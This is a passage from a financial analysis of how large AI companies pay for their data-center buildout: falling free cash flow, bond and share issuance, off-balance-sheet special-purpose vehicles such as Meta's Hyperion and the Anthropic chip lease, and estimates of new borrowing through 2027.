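The other companies report the same line items, but their financial positions vary a lot. The table gives recent figures for five of them. The dates differ, and Oracle's figures are the oldest.

| Company | Free cash flow | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | From $24.5 billion to −$9.1 billion, quarters to September 2025 and 2026 | Long-term: from $21.6 billion to $125.1 billion, over the same year |
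| Amazon | From $26 billion to $1 billion, years to March 2025 and 2026 | Long-term: $66 billion at the end of 2025, then $57.5 billion of new borrowing by June 2026 |
| Meta | From $12 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to −$2.1 billion, reported in October | From $58.7 billion at the end of 2025 to about $109 billion in November 2026 |
| Microsoft | Down 22% in the quarter to March 2026 | Long-term: from $60 billion in 2020 to $40 billion in 2025 |
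| Oracle | From $9.5 billion to −$13.2 billion, years to November 2024 and 2025 | From about $93 billion in May 2025 to about $108 billion in November 2025 |

On these figures, Microsoft was not "burning through cash." Its free cash flow was lower than a year earlier but still positive, and it owed less than it had in 2020. Ficenec (2026), in *Have delayed mega-IPOs intensified pressure on AI funding?*, gives the Microsoft and Amazon figures and cautions that Microsoft's contracts for future construction and purchases, which mostly don't count as debt, had grown much faster than its borrowing.

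Amazon's free cash flow had fallen from a comfortable surplus to almost nothing in a year. It had no shortfall to cover at the end of March 2026, but it sold $57.5 billion of bonds between March and June. Meta reported a shortfall of $2.1 billion and raised tens of billions from lenders and shareholders in 2026. Both companies raised far more than they would need to cover one bad quarter, so they were probably raising money ahead of spending they had already planned, while investors were still willing to provide it.

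For most of these companies, the claim that they are using up accumulated cash is less well supported than the claim that their businesses have stopped, or nearly stopped, producing more cash than they invest. That is still a big change. For years these companies gave tens of billions back to shareholders, and some of them are now asking shareholders for money.

### Oracle

Oracle had little accumulated cash to spend. It began its 2026 financial year, in June 2025, with about $11 billion in cash and securities and about $93 billion of debt, much of it from older acquisitions and share buybacks. Its results show that spending on the AI buildout quickly overtook its income.

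| $ billion | Year to May 2024 | Year to May 2025 | Year to November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 18.7 | 20.8 | 22.3 |
| Capital expenditure | 6.9 | 21.2 | 35.5 |
| Free cash flow | 11.8 | −0.4 | −13.2 |

The pattern is the same as Larch's. Operating cash flow rose in every period shown, and by the last one capital expenditure was 159% of it. For Alphabet in the third quarter of 2026, a bad quarter by its standards, the figure was 121%. Most of Oracle's deficit came in the three months from September to November 2025, when operations brought in about $2 billion and the company spent $12 billion.

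Oracle's growing debt wasn't visible in its cash balance either. It sold $18 billion of bonds in September 2025, and its cash and securities had risen to nearly $20 billion by the end of November. But its net debt rose over the six months through November, from roughly $81 billion to $88 billion, or about four years of operating cash flow. Alphabet, by contrast, still had more cash and securities than debt at the end of June 2026, even without SpaceX and the new shares.

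Oracle has a reasonable defense. It was spending to serve signed contracts, and by November 2025 customers had committed to pay it $523 billion for services it had yet to deliver. Its executives said most of the capital expenditure went on equipment that would soon earn revenue, because Oracle rented the buildings from other companies. Those rents are also a large obligation. The executives also said some customers might bring their own chips and some suppliers might rent chips to Oracle instead of selling them, either of which would reduce what Oracle had to borrow.

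Oracle pays for the equipment at the start and customers pay over several years, so every new contract increases the shortfall before reducing it. A large part of the backlog also came from one customer, OpenAI, which makes the promised revenue less certain. In December 2025 Oracle expected capital expenditure of about $50 billion for the financial year to May 2026, more than twice its operating cash flow over the previous twelve months.

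Two months later, on February 1, 2026, Oracle in effect conceded that its own cash would not be enough when it announced that it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion during the year. About half would come from shares and securities that convert into shares, and it sold $25 billion of bonds almost at once. Raising half the money from shareholders was more cautious than borrowing it all, but a company that has to raise about twice its yearly operating cash flow from outsiders depends on their confidence in a way that Microsoft doesn't. A reader can update the comparison by checking Oracle's accounts for the quarter to August 2026 to see whether the yearly shortfall was still growing.

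### The money that replaced internal cash

The companies have raised the difference mainly from bondholders, but share sales have become surprisingly large.

| When | Company | What it sold | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Oracle | Bonds | $18 billion |
| Late 2025 | Alphabet | Bonds | About $17.5 billion |
| Late 2025 | Amazon | Bonds | $15 billion |
| January to March 2026 | Alphabet | Debt, including a 100-year note | $31.4 billion |
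| February 2026 | Oracle | Bonds | $25 billion |
| First half of 2026 | Meta | Bonds | $25 billion |
| March 2026 | Amazon | Bonds | $40 billion |
| April to June 2026 | Alphabet | Debt | $24.8 billion |
| June 2026 | Amazon | Bonds | $17.5 billion |
| June 2026 | Alphabet | Shares | $49.6 billion |
| July to September 2026 | Alphabet | Bonds | $28.7 billion |
| July to September 2026 | Alphabet | Shares | $12.4 billion |
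| By mid-November 2026 | Meta | Shares | $37.5 billion |
| Early November 2026 | Meta | Dollar bonds | $15 billion |
| November 12, 2026 | Meta | Euro bonds | €9 billion |

Meta sold its first bond in August 2022. Its €9 billion sale in November was its first in euros and came in six parts. The part that matures in 2065 makes headlines but accounts for only €1.5 billion. Meta will pay 6.4% a year on it, or €96 million, and over 39 years the interest will come to about two and a half times the amount borrowed. Rijo reports from news coverage that investors placed a record €53 billion of orders for the whole sale.

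Debt with such distant repayment dates is the safest kind for the borrower, although it is often taken as a sign of desperation. Meta has to pay interest every year but doesn't have to repay the principal for decades, long after the chips it is buying have worn out. That mismatch is mostly a risk for the lender. Alphabet's 100-year note, sold in February 2026, raised only £1 billion, which is trivial for a company of its size, so it is better evidence of investors' trust in Alphabet than of Alphabet's need for money.

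Gerut reports that Alphabet raised $84.8 billion from share sales in June, but that was the announced size of the plan. Alphabet's accounts show that it had received $49.6 billion by the end of June, and the $12.4 billion from the next quarter brings the total to $62 billion. The amount received is the right figure for working out how the buildout was paid for.

Some of these shares also work like debt until they convert. About $19 billion of the June money came from preferred shares that cost Alphabet 6.25% a year, or about $1.2 billion, until they become ordinary shares. Because they count as equity, Alphabet's net debt looks lower than it would if the company had borrowed the same amount.

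Alphabet spent $28.3 billion buying back its own shares in the first half of 2025 and nothing in the first half of 2026. Stopping buybacks is a company's cheapest source of cash because it involves no interest or new shareholders, but a company can use it only once. Meta has prepared to sell up to $60 billion more in shares.

### Large profits and the freedom to cut

Many investors would reply that none of this is dangerous, because these companies are among the most profitable in history and could spend less whenever they want. Alphabet's figures support this argument. If its capital expenditure in the third quarter had been the same as a year earlier, its free cash flow would have been $18.3 billion instead of minus $9.1 billion. Cutting capital expenditure by 18% would have brought it to break-even. Oracle would have needed a larger cut, 37%, to break even in the year to November 2025.

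Interest isn't yet a burden for Alphabet either. It paid $1.3 billion in interest in the second quarter, five times as much as a year earlier, but it earned slightly more than that in interest on its savings, and its operating income was $40.8 billion. Operating income is the right figure to use here because net income includes gains in the value of shareholdings, which provide no cash until the shares are sold. Those gains made up most of Alphabet's $112 billion net income that quarter. More than half of Amazon's $30 billion profit in the first quarter of 2026 also came from a higher valuation of Anthropic.

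Ficenec gives another version of the reply, which compares debt with shareholders' equity, the value left for the owners after subtracting all debts. Amazon's long-term debt fell from 35% of its equity in 2020 to 16% at the end of 2025, and Microsoft's fell from 51% to 12%. By that measure, the risk had gone down. But Amazon's ratio was already out of date when he wrote in June, because the company had borrowed another $57.5 billion since March. Assuming it repaid nothing, that brings its debt to about 30% of its end-of-2025 equity, most of the way back to the 2020 level.

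It is harder to judge how free they are to cut spending. Alphabet has signed $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. These cover many years and more than data centers, but they must limit how fast the company can slow down. Ficenec argues that Microsoft and Amazon now rely so heavily on AI for earnings growth that stopping would be difficult. Investors may not reward restraint either. Alphabet's shares fell more than 11% after its October results, but the analysts Gerut quotes complained about slow growth in search as well as about money. On balance, the reply is convincing for Alphabet and Microsoft but less so for Oracle, which has promised customers computing power that it still has to build.

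In 2025 Goldman Sachs Asset Management said that about 90% of AI infrastructure spending would come from operating cash flow. The simplest way to test this forecast is to divide a company's operating cash flow by its capital expenditure. Alphabet's ratio was 202% in the third quarter of 2025, enough to cover its capital expenditure twice. Over the first nine months of 2026 the ratio was 96%, which still fits the forecast, but in the third quarter alone it was 82%, below the forecast 90%. Amazon's and Microsoft's operating cash flow still covered all of their capital expenditure up to March 2026. Oracle's ratio had already fallen to 63% in 2025.

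The test is generous because it assumes that a company can spend all its operating cash on capital expenditure. In the first half of 2026, Alphabet used $17.3 billion of that cash for dividends and payments related to staff share awards, and the rest would have covered 84% of its capital expenditure. In the nine months to September, it also raised about $147 billion from lenders and shareholders, more than the $132 billion it spent on property and equipment. The forecast was roughly right about where the money for data centers would come from, at least until the summer, but it gave little indication of how much these companies would raise for everything else. If Alphabet's operations bring in as much cash in the fourth quarter of 2026 as in the third, they will cover between 58% and 67% of its planned capital expenditure.

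## Finding debt that is kept off company balance sheets

Meta had about $109 billion of debt in November 2026. That figure excludes the $27.3 billion that investors lent to build Hyperion, a data center campus in Louisiana, because the borrower is a separate company and the loan isn't on Meta's balance sheet. But Meta will rent the whole campus and has promised to cover part of the loss if it leaves early and the site has fallen in value.

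Such arrangements are legal and increasingly common. *Emerging Litigation Risks in Financing AI Data Centers Boom* (2026), a client note from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that technology companies moved more than $120 billion of data center spending off their balance sheets in under two years. *Financing the Data Center Boom*, from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, explains that the arrangements appeal to hyperscalers because they can keep building without raising the debt ratios on which their credit ratings depend.

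### How a special-purpose vehicle borrows

A special-purpose vehicle is a separate company that owns an asset, such as a data center or a stock of chips, and borrows against it. If it can't pay, its lenders can normally claim only what it owns and whatever other companies have promised it. For a data center, the usual steps are:

1. The future tenant and an investment fund set up the vehicle and put in equity, money that the vehicle doesn't have to repay. The tenant often keeps a minority stake.
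2. Insurers, funds and other investors lend the rest. Sometimes they lend to the investment fund's side of the venture instead of to the company that owns the building. Skadden's *Structured Finance Is Playing a Key Role* calls this "back leverage" and describes it as a feature of most such joint ventures.
3. The tenant signs a lease, and its rent pays the interest and repays the loan.
4. The tenant may also give a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up part of the loss if the site is worth less than an agreed amount when the lease ends.
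5. Accountants decide who reports the debt. Under US rules, a company has to include the vehicle's debt in its own accounts if it controls the decisions that matter most to the vehicle's results and also stands to gain or lose significantly from them.

Companies finance chips in much the same way. Columbia Business School describes vehicles that buy chips and lease them to hyperscalers, neoclouds or other AI companies, which get the computing power without paying for it up front.

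A short lease can add much less to the tenant's reported obligations than a long one. US rules count a renewal period only if the tenant is "reasonably certain" to renew, which means a likelihood above 70% (Fortune, 2026), and a technology company can plausibly argue that its needs are too hard to predict. Its landlord still wants security before building something so expensive, and the guarantee provides it. A short lease with a guarantee can therefore protect lenders almost as well as a long lease.

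### One site on four sets of books

Rowan, a hypothetical hyperscaler, wants a $10 billion data center. It sets up a vehicle, Hazel, with an investment fund, Aspen. Aspen puts in $1.6 billion and Rowan $0.4 billion, and an insurer, Birch, lends Hazel the other $8 billion for 20 years at 6% interest. Rowan agrees to rent the site for four years at $900 million a year, with options to renew for up to 20 years in all. About $700 million of each year's rent goes to Birch and the rest to Hazel's owners, Aspen and Rowan.

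| Company | During construction | Once the lease starts |
|---|---|---|
| Hazel, the vehicle | $8 billion of debt, in private accounts | The same, falling as it repays |
| Rowan, the tenant | A $0.4 billion stake; the lease and guarantee only in the notes | The stake, plus a lease liability of $3.1 billion |
| Aspen, the fund | A $1.6 billion stake | The same |
| Birch, the lender | $8 billion of bonds, listed as an asset | The same, falling as Hazel repays |

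Rowan doesn't control Hazel, so it leaves Hazel's debt out of its accounts. Aspen, like most investment funds, reports the value of its stake, not the debts of the companies it invests in. Only Hazel reports the $8 billion as debt, and it shows its accounts to its investors and hardly anyone else. Anyone adding up the debt of listed companies will find none for this site.

When the lease starts, Rowan has to record the rent it has promised. Four years of rent come to $3.6 billion, or about $3.1 billion after discounting at 6%. If Rowan had signed for the full 20 years, the rent would have been $18 billion, or about $10.3 billion after discounting. The second table compares the results of different counts just after the lease starts.

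| What the count includes | Four-year lease | 20-year lease |
|---|---|---|
| Loans and bonds of listed companies | $0 | $0 |
| Loans, bonds and leases of listed companies | $3.1 billion | $10.3 billion |
| Loans and bonds of every company, including vehicles | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| Loans, bonds and leases of every company | $11.1 billion | $18.3 billion |

Only the third count matches the amount investors lent. The fourth counts much of the borrowing twice, as adding Larch's rent to Alder's loan did. If Rowan controlled Hazel, Rowan would put the $8 billion on its own balance sheet and leave out the lease, because a company can't owe rent to itself.

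The guarantee matters if Rowan leaves. A simple version works like this, with no payment if the site is worth more than the guaranteed value:

payment = guaranteed value − market value, up to a cap

After four years, Hazel still owes Birch about $7 billion. Suppose Rowan leaves then, having guaranteed that the site would be worth $7 billion, with its payment capped at $5 billion. If the site is worth $4 billion, Rowan pays $3 billion and Birch gets all its money back, though the owners lose their $2 billion. If the site is worth $1 billion, Rowan pays $5 billion and Birch loses $1 billion.

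US rules require Rowan to record a liability for the guarantee only to the extent that it will probably have to pay. So the obligation can stay off its balance sheet for years and then appear when data centers have lost value, when Rowan's other AI investments are also likely to be doing badly.

### Hyperion

Hyperion uses the same plan with a higher share of debt. Meta owns 20% of the venture, and funds managed by Blue Owl Capital own 80%. Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Seal $30 Billion Private Capital Deal for AI* (2025) reports that Morgan Stanley arranged more than $27 billion of debt and about $2.5 billion of equity, so lenders supplied over 90% of the money.

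The development budget of about $27 billion covers buildings, power, cooling and connectivity, according to Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025). Meta will presumably buy the chips separately and report them in its own capital expenditure. The money raised exceeds the budget by nearly $3 billion, and some of the difference probably pays interest to bondholders until the rent begins.

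The borrower is a vehicle called Beignet Investor. Meta says that Pimco and other selected investors bought the bonds in a private sale, and Fortune (2025) reported that BlackRock took more than $3 billion of them. Beignet appears to be Blue Owl's side of the joint venture, because S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject* (2025) describes debt that Beignet issued "to finance its partnership with Meta Platforms". Fortune describes Beignet as the joint venture itself, but S&P rated the debt, so its description is more likely to be right. If so, the bondholders probably have a claim on Blue Owl's stake in the campus rather than directly on the buildings.

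Meta committed to a lease of only four years, with options to extend. Bisnow, a property news site, reports that leases on this scale usually run for at least ten years. It also reports that Meta's executives have called flexibility central to the appeal of these vehicles, because they don't know how much computing power they will need to train AI models. Meta therefore has a business reason for a short lease as well as an accounting one.

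*Study*, by the investment blogger findvalue23, gives more of the terms. The lease starts on June 1, 2029, and can run for five four-year periods. If construction is late, Meta still has to pay full rent, which it gets back gradually as credits. Meta also covers costs beyond 105% of the budget, so the investors' share of any overrun is capped at about $1.35 billion. These terms put most of the construction risk on Meta.

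If Meta leaves, it may have to make a capped payment to the venture, based on what the campus is worth at the time. This guarantee covers the first 16 years of operations. Meta can leave after 4, 8, 12 or 16 years, and if it stays beyond the 16th year, it owes rent until the 20th. Meta's rent or guarantee therefore supports the debt for about 20 years, although the guarantee is weaker than rent because it is conditional and capped. If Meta left, the owners would also need to find a new tenant for a two-gigawatt campus in rural Louisiana, which few companies could use.

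Meta's auditor, EY, accepted that Meta could leave the debt out of its accounts, but listed the decision as a critical audit matter, a label for important questions that required especially difficult judgment. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026), a column in a capital markets magazine, treats this as support for its earlier complaint that Meta's accounting doesn't fit well with the risk investors think they are taking. EY's label suggests that the answer wasn't obvious, though it doesn't mean the accounting was wrong. In economic terms, the debt depends so heavily on Meta that a cautious reader should add it to Meta's own.

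Meta made a similar deal with BlackRock in the summer of 2026 for a site in El Paso, Texas. Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet* reports that the project will have $12.5 billion of debt, the same ownership split and another four-year lease that Meta can extend to 20 years. Meta's guarantees have a combined threshold of about $13 billion, which on paper is enough to cover all the debt at first but declines over time.

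### The chips that Anthropic rents

The $35 billion chip deal that Palihapitiya cited in October dates from June 2026. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged the money for chips that Anthropic would rent. Broadcom (2026), which supplies the chips, announced that the chips would provide more than a gigawatt of computing power at sites run by the data center company Fluidstack. According to The Paypers, they are tensor processing units, AI chips that Broadcom makes with Google. Webindia123 reports that Palihapitiya, citing the bank UBS, called the deal the largest private credit deal on record. By his figures, direct lenders lent only about $23 billion to US companies owned by private equity in the same quarter.

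Apollo's financing arm, Atlas SP Partners, set up and owns the vehicle. Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* explains that the vehicle used the borrowed money to buy the chips, and that Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. Anthropic didn't borrow the money, so the debt isn't on its books. The debt has three layers, and Quartz (2026) reports their terms.

| Notes | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
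|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasuries | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

The layers of debt add up to $34.5 billion. If the $35 billion in the announcement includes equity, the owners put in about $500 million, or 1.4% of the total, which leaves lenders almost no cushion. But Chicago Booth describes the whole $35 billion as debt, so the difference may be rounding.

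Anthropic's role is simpler than Meta's at Hyperion because Anthropic pays rent and the supplier, Broadcom, makes the promise about the asset's value. Broadcom covers interest on the A notes if Anthropic's payments fall short. If Anthropic stops paying altogether, the vehicle can sell the chips, and Broadcom's support applies if the sale doesn't raise enough to repay the A notes.

Suppose Anthropic stopped paying before the vehicle had repaid any of its debt, and Broadcom had to cover the whole shortfall on the A notes. If the chips sold for $32 billion, the A noteholders would get their $30 billion back and the B noteholders would get $2 billion of their $4.5 billion. If the chips sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would owe $10 billion and the B noteholders would get nothing.

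The second outcome is more likely if Anthropic's trouble comes from weak demand for AI, because other buyers would then want fewer chips too. If Anthropic had instead lost its customers to a rival, that rival might well want the chips. But the chips are specialized, and few companies could use $35 billion worth of them.

Broadcom gets a large sale, and in return it takes on much of the risk that the customer won't pay. Nvidia did something comparable for CoreWeave in September 2025, when it agreed to a $6.3 billion deal to buy CoreWeave's unsold data center capacity through early 2032. Chicago Booth calls this kind of supplier support one of the least transparent parts of the market and says nobody can measure it reliably.

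A single chip purchase can therefore appear as debt in the vehicle's accounts, as a lease in Anthropic's and as a guarantee in Broadcom's. Only the vehicle's debt belongs in a count of AI debt, but anyone judging Broadcom's own risk should add the guarantee to the company's debts.

### Where to look in a company's accounts

A listed company describes most of these obligations in the notes to its quarterly and annual reports. A few search terms find nearly all of them:

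- "Not yet commenced" leads to leases that the company has signed but that haven't started.
- "Non-cancelable" or "purchase commitments" leads to contracts for chips, power and cloud computing.
- "Guarantee" leads to promises about the value of buildings and equipment.
- "Variable interest entity" is the accounting term for vehicles like the ones described above. If a company has a significant interest in one but leaves its debt out, US rules require an estimate of the company's "maximum exposure to loss".

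Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note in its first-quarter accounts, reports that at the end of March the company had $182.9 billion of leases that hadn't started, some of which run for 30 years. It also had $237.7 billion of contracts it couldn't cancel, mostly for cloud capacity, servers and data centers. Together they came to $420.6 billion, about seven times the $58.7 billion of debt on Meta's balance sheet at the end of 2025.

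The note contains smaller items that are easy to miss. Meta may have to buy up to $14.7 billion of cloud capacity over five years, but it will owe less if the provider finds other customers. A purchase agreement also restricted $5 billion of Meta's money market funds, so Meta couldn't use that money for anything else.

The payment dates also matter, because Meta does not have to pay either total in full soon. Of the $237.7 billion, it had to pay $42.3 billion during the rest of 2026 and $47.7 billion in 2027, so about 60% falls due after 2027. The leases start between 2026 and 2036.

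A company's total for leases not yet begun can fall because some of those leases have started, so a drop doesn't necessarily mean that the company has promised less. Meta's figure has only gone up so far. OpenCapital, a financial data site, puts it at $52.6 billion in June 2025. A year later it was $279 billion, and BTW Media reports that Meta signed another $68 billion of data center leases in July.

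### What the large companies' disclosures add up to

The table adds the latest available figures for three companies. Microsoft's figure comes from the financial news service 9fin, which reports that the company's off-balance-sheet leases grew from $92.7 billion to $329.1 billion in one financial year.

| Company | Obligation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Purchase commitments, autumn 2026 | $924.4 billion |
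| Microsoft | Leases off the balance sheet, latest financial year | $329.1 billion |
| Meta | Leases not yet begun, June 2026 | $279.0 billion |
| Meta | Data center leases signed in July 2026 | About $68 billion |
| Meta | Purchase commitments, March 2026 | $237.7 billion |
| Meta | Purchase commitments added in April 2026 | About $24 billion |
| Total | | About $1.86 trillion |

This total leaves out Amazon, Oracle, Nvidia and SpaceX, as well as Alphabet's leases and Microsoft's purchase commitments. 9fin's total for a group that includes all seven companies is $2.7 trillion, or 77% of everything they owe or have promised to pay. SpaceX is the only one whose obligations are mostly on its balance sheet. The Federal Reserve's total is fairly close, at more than $3 trillion for a slightly different group that includes Broadcom but not SpaceX.

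Leases alone have grown very quickly. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) cites a count by the rating agency Moody's that the five largest US hyperscalers had $969 billion of data center lease commitments at the end of 2025, including $662 billion for leases that hadn't started. About seven months later, Microsoft and Meta together had roughly $676 billion of such leases.

Most of the $2.7 trillion is a promise to pay for things that suppliers haven't delivered yet, and in many cases nobody has borrowed the money to build them, so it would be wrong to call the total hidden debt. The amount already borrowed through special-purpose vehicles is much smaller. Quinn Emanuel's figure of $120 billion, plus the El Paso debt and the three layers of the Anthropic deal, comes to about $167 billion. That is probably too low, since other companies did deals after March. Columbia Business School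 estimates that data centers have attracted $200 billion to $250 billion of private credit, but that figure includes ordinary loans to developers.

If Palihapitiya's range of $340 billion to $400 billion leaves these vehicles out, adding $167 billion would raise it by between 42% and 49%. The new range would be $507 billion to $567 billion, which is still below $1 trillion.

Lease commitments are a better guide to future borrowing. When Meta signs a 20-year lease on a building that doesn't exist yet, the developer can borrow against the lease.

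### The weaknesses Ares described

In November 2026 Ares Management, a large private lender, published research on off-balance-sheet AI deals. Ares had studied details of deals it had been asked to finance, which outsiders rarely see. Dubitsky (2026) quotes several passages from the research in the newsletter *AI Bubble*. Dubitsky chose the passages and was already a harsh critic of the credit ratings on AI debt, so the research as a whole may be milder than these passages.

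Ares's most important point is that a contract may release the company from its promises if a site is out of service too often, power costs rise above a limit, or an event beyond the company's control prevents it from performing (force majeure). Investors who thought they were lending to a strong company would then depend on the building alone for repayment. Dubitsky says Oracle has already used a force majeure clause, which he considers a serious warning for the other deals.

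These exits also affect how debt should be counted. Dubitsky points out that every exit reduces the guarantee's burden on the company that gave it and increases the lender's risk. A reader who adds the full value of a guarantee to the tenant's debt and also treats the lender as fully protected is ignoring the exits, even though either the tenant or the lender has to bear the risk.

Ares also found that some sites have very little property insurance. It values the El Paso site at about $14 billion, but the insurance is capped at $450 million, or 3% of that value. A fire or tornado that destroyed a tenth of the site would cause about $1.4 billion of damage, and the insurance would pay less than a third. According to Ares, Meta would lose a site and have to reroute some work, while the lenders could lose all their collateral because they have a claim only on the rent, not the building. This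 loan arrangement fits the back leverage Skadden describes.

It isn't clear how El Paso's guarantees would apply after a disaster. Guarantees of this kind normally cover a tenant leaving, and a contract may treat a destroyed building differently, so lenders need to see the terms.

In the third criticism, Ares says the borrowers (AI companies and their backers) follow the habits of venture capital, which it sums up as "bet the farm, repeatedly". An insurer that buys their bonds gets an extra 0.5 to 1 percentage point of interest, or $5 million to $10 million a year on $1 billion, while a venture investor taking similar risks hopes to make 50 to 100 times the original stake. The comparison is a little unfair to deals like Hyperion, where the main promise comes from a profitable company with an older business, but it applies better to deals that depend on an AI lab.

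Like Ares, PIMCO worries about the contracts. PIMCO, which bought Hyperion's bonds, lists clauses on termination, construction delays, power cuts and damage that can reduce payments below what the debt requires. It says it turns down deals if it can't study the contracts. It also prefers loans that contracted payments will fully repay. Hyperion's contracted rent covers only four years at a time, so PIMCO presumably decided that Meta's guarantee was nearly as good.

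### Disclosure, security and strong tenants

Defenders of these deals have good answers to some of the criticism. Calling the debt hidden is an exaggeration, because Meta announced Hyperion's lease and guarantee publicly, S&P rated the bonds and EY drew attention to the accounting. Most of the lenders are professionals who can ask for the contracts and refuse to lend. A loan that depends on rent from Meta is also safer than many ordinary corporate loans.

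But Hyperion is unusually well documented. MTS's *Hyperion SPV ($27.3B), Annotated* (2026), a set of anonymous notes on the deal, says that about a dozen US campuses of at least a gigawatt were under construction in May 2026. Hyperion was the only one with a full credit opinion published by a rating agency. For the others, a reader may be able to find the tenant's total lease commitments but not the amount borrowed against each site.

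Ares itself has made the case for strong leases. EconoTimes' *Asset Managers Emphasize Long Leases as AI Data-Center Credit Risks Draw Scrutiny* (2026), an account of a Reuters report from late October, names Ares, Blue Owl and Blackstone as relying on multiyear tenant contracts for protection. This doesn't necessarily contradict the November research. A long lease with few exits is good protection, and a lender that negotiates such leases has a commercial interest in criticizing competitors who accept worse ones. That interest is also a reason to treat Ares's warnings with some care.

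The quality of new deals seems to be declining. Octus, a credit news service, reports that within 18 months the market moved away from top-quality tenants in the best locations, whose leases made them pay nearly all of a building's costs. Newer deals have thinner margins between income and debt payments, and some allow a tenant to transfer its lease to another company. If a strong tenant can transfer its lease and stop being responsible for the rent, its credit rating does little to protect the lender.

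A lease also can't fully protect lenders before it starts or after a loan falls due. Moody's has warned about construction delays and about loans that come due between 2027 and 2029. Hyperion's rent doesn't begin until the middle of 2029. Its bondholders are better protected than most because Meta has to pay even if the building is late. But a developer with a three-year construction loan and a weaker contract could have to find a new lender before collecting any rent.

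Separate vehicles may also fail together. Schmedders (2026) summarizes the risk as "Different deals, same customer" in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*. A lender that owns bonds from Hyperion and El Paso has lent to two vehicles in different states with different co-owners, but Meta's rent and guarantees support both.

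## Estimating how much more will be borrowed through 2027

The figures that show whether a company is using up its cash also show how much it will have to borrow. Two equations connect them:

outside funding needed = capital expenditure + payments to shareholders − operating cash flow − cash drawn down

new debt = outside funding needed − share sales

New debt here means the increase in what a company owes, not the amount of bonds it issues.

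Alphabet's second quarter of 2026 is a good test of the equations. The company spent $44.9 billion on equipment and buildings and $9.3 billion on dividends and staff share awards, while its operations brought in $39.1 billion. It also added $34.6 billion to its cash and easily sold securities, which counts as a negative drawdown. It therefore needed $49.7 billion from outside by the first equation. It sold $49.6 billion of shares, so it should have borrowed about $0.1 billion. But it borrowed $21.1 billion, mainly because it also bought $20.3 billion of stakes in private companies, which the equations leave out. For companies that keep buying such stakes, the estimate is closer to a minimum than a forecast of borrowing.

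### From $870 billion to $1.3 trillion

S&P Global Ratings, in *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026), forecasts that the combined capital expenditure of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX will exceed $1.3 trillion in 2027. Its figure for 2026, about $870 billion, is unconfirmed but plausible. The Columbia economist Van Nieuwerburgh, in *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), projects more than $800 billion for the five companies other than SpaceX.

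On these figures, spending rises by about $430 billion. If operating cash flow rises by $150 billion, the gap between the two widens by about $280 billion. The full shortfall for 2027 is larger, because $280 billion is only the increase from the year before.

If the six companies' operating cash flow in 2026 is roughly $700 billion, or 80% of their capital expenditure, the whole shortfall is $170 billion in 2026 and $450 billion in 2027, before any payments to shareholders. The 80% is a starting assumption. Alphabet's operating cash flow covered 82% of its capital expenditure in the third quarter. Oracle's covered a smaller share in 2025, and Amazon's and Microsoft's covered larger shares up to March 2026.

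### Low, middle and high cases

The companies have given fairly clear guidance for 2026 but little for 2027. On later spending, AsiaOne's *Big-ticket tech deals need to keep pace with AI boom* (2026) reports only that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have signaled that AI spending won't slow. Oracle plans to raise $40 billion from lenders and shareholders in the financial year ending May 2027, according to FactSet (2026).

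The three cases below start from that guidance and take their growth from outside forecasts:

- The middle case uses S&P's $1.3 trillion.
- The high case borrows a growth rate from the research firm TrendForce. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that TrendForce expects nine large cloud companies, four of them Chinese, to spend 60% more in 2027 than in 2026. The same growth would take the six US companies to about $1.4 trillion.
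- In the low case, construction delays push some sites into 2028, and spending reaches only $1.1 trillion.

The other figures are assumptions. Payments to shareholders are $80 billion in every case. Alphabet would account for about $35 billion of that if it kept paying at its first-half rate. Share sales of $100 billion would match what Alphabet and Meta together raised in 2026 up to mid-November.

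| 2027, $ billion | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | 1,100 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
| Payments to shareholders | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Operating cash flow | 900 | 850 | 780 |
| Cash drawn down | 80 | 30 | −50 |
| Outside funding needed | 200 | 500 | 750 |
| Share sales | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| New debt | 100 | 400 | 700 |

A quick check of the middle case uses FactSet's finding that the five companies' new debt rose from 9% of capital expenditure in the 2024 financial year to 32% in the twelve months to mid-2026. Applying the 32% share to $1.3 trillion gives $416 billion.

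The range is wide because new debt is the difference between two very large numbers. If capital expenditure were 10% above the middle case and nothing else changed, new debt would rise by $130 billion, or about a third. When the companies issue their 2027 guidance, usually with the results they publish early in the year, a reader can use it to replace the first row and narrow the range considerably.

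The low case is also optimistic, because it combines slower spending with strong cash flow. If the companies instead cut spending to $1.1 trillion because customers were leaving, operating cash flow might stay at $700 billion, and nobody might want to buy new shares. After drawing down $30 billion of cash, the six would have to borrow $450 billion, which is more than in the middle case even though they would be spending $200 billion less.

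Other companies borrow for AI too. The five cloud companies' bonds made up 38% to 49% of the $599 billion of AI debt that the unnamed data provider counted for 2026. If the six companies had a similar share in 2027, their $400 billion in the middle case would imply roughly $810 billion to $1.05 trillion for all borrowers. The conversion is rough because it applies a share of issuance to a figure for new debt, but it suggests that the Federal Reserve's total of $1.1 trillion could come close to doubling by the end of 2027. The low case implies $200 billion to $260 billion, a rise of around a fifth. If a reader had set 25% beforehand as the threshold for a significant rise, Palihapitiya's prediction would narrowly fail in the low case and easily pass in the middle one.

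Capital expenditure can also fall without borrowing falling, if companies rent more of their campuses from special-purpose vehicles, as Meta does at Hyperion. If spending were low in 2027, a reader would have to check whether leases had risen before concluding that the buildout had slowed.

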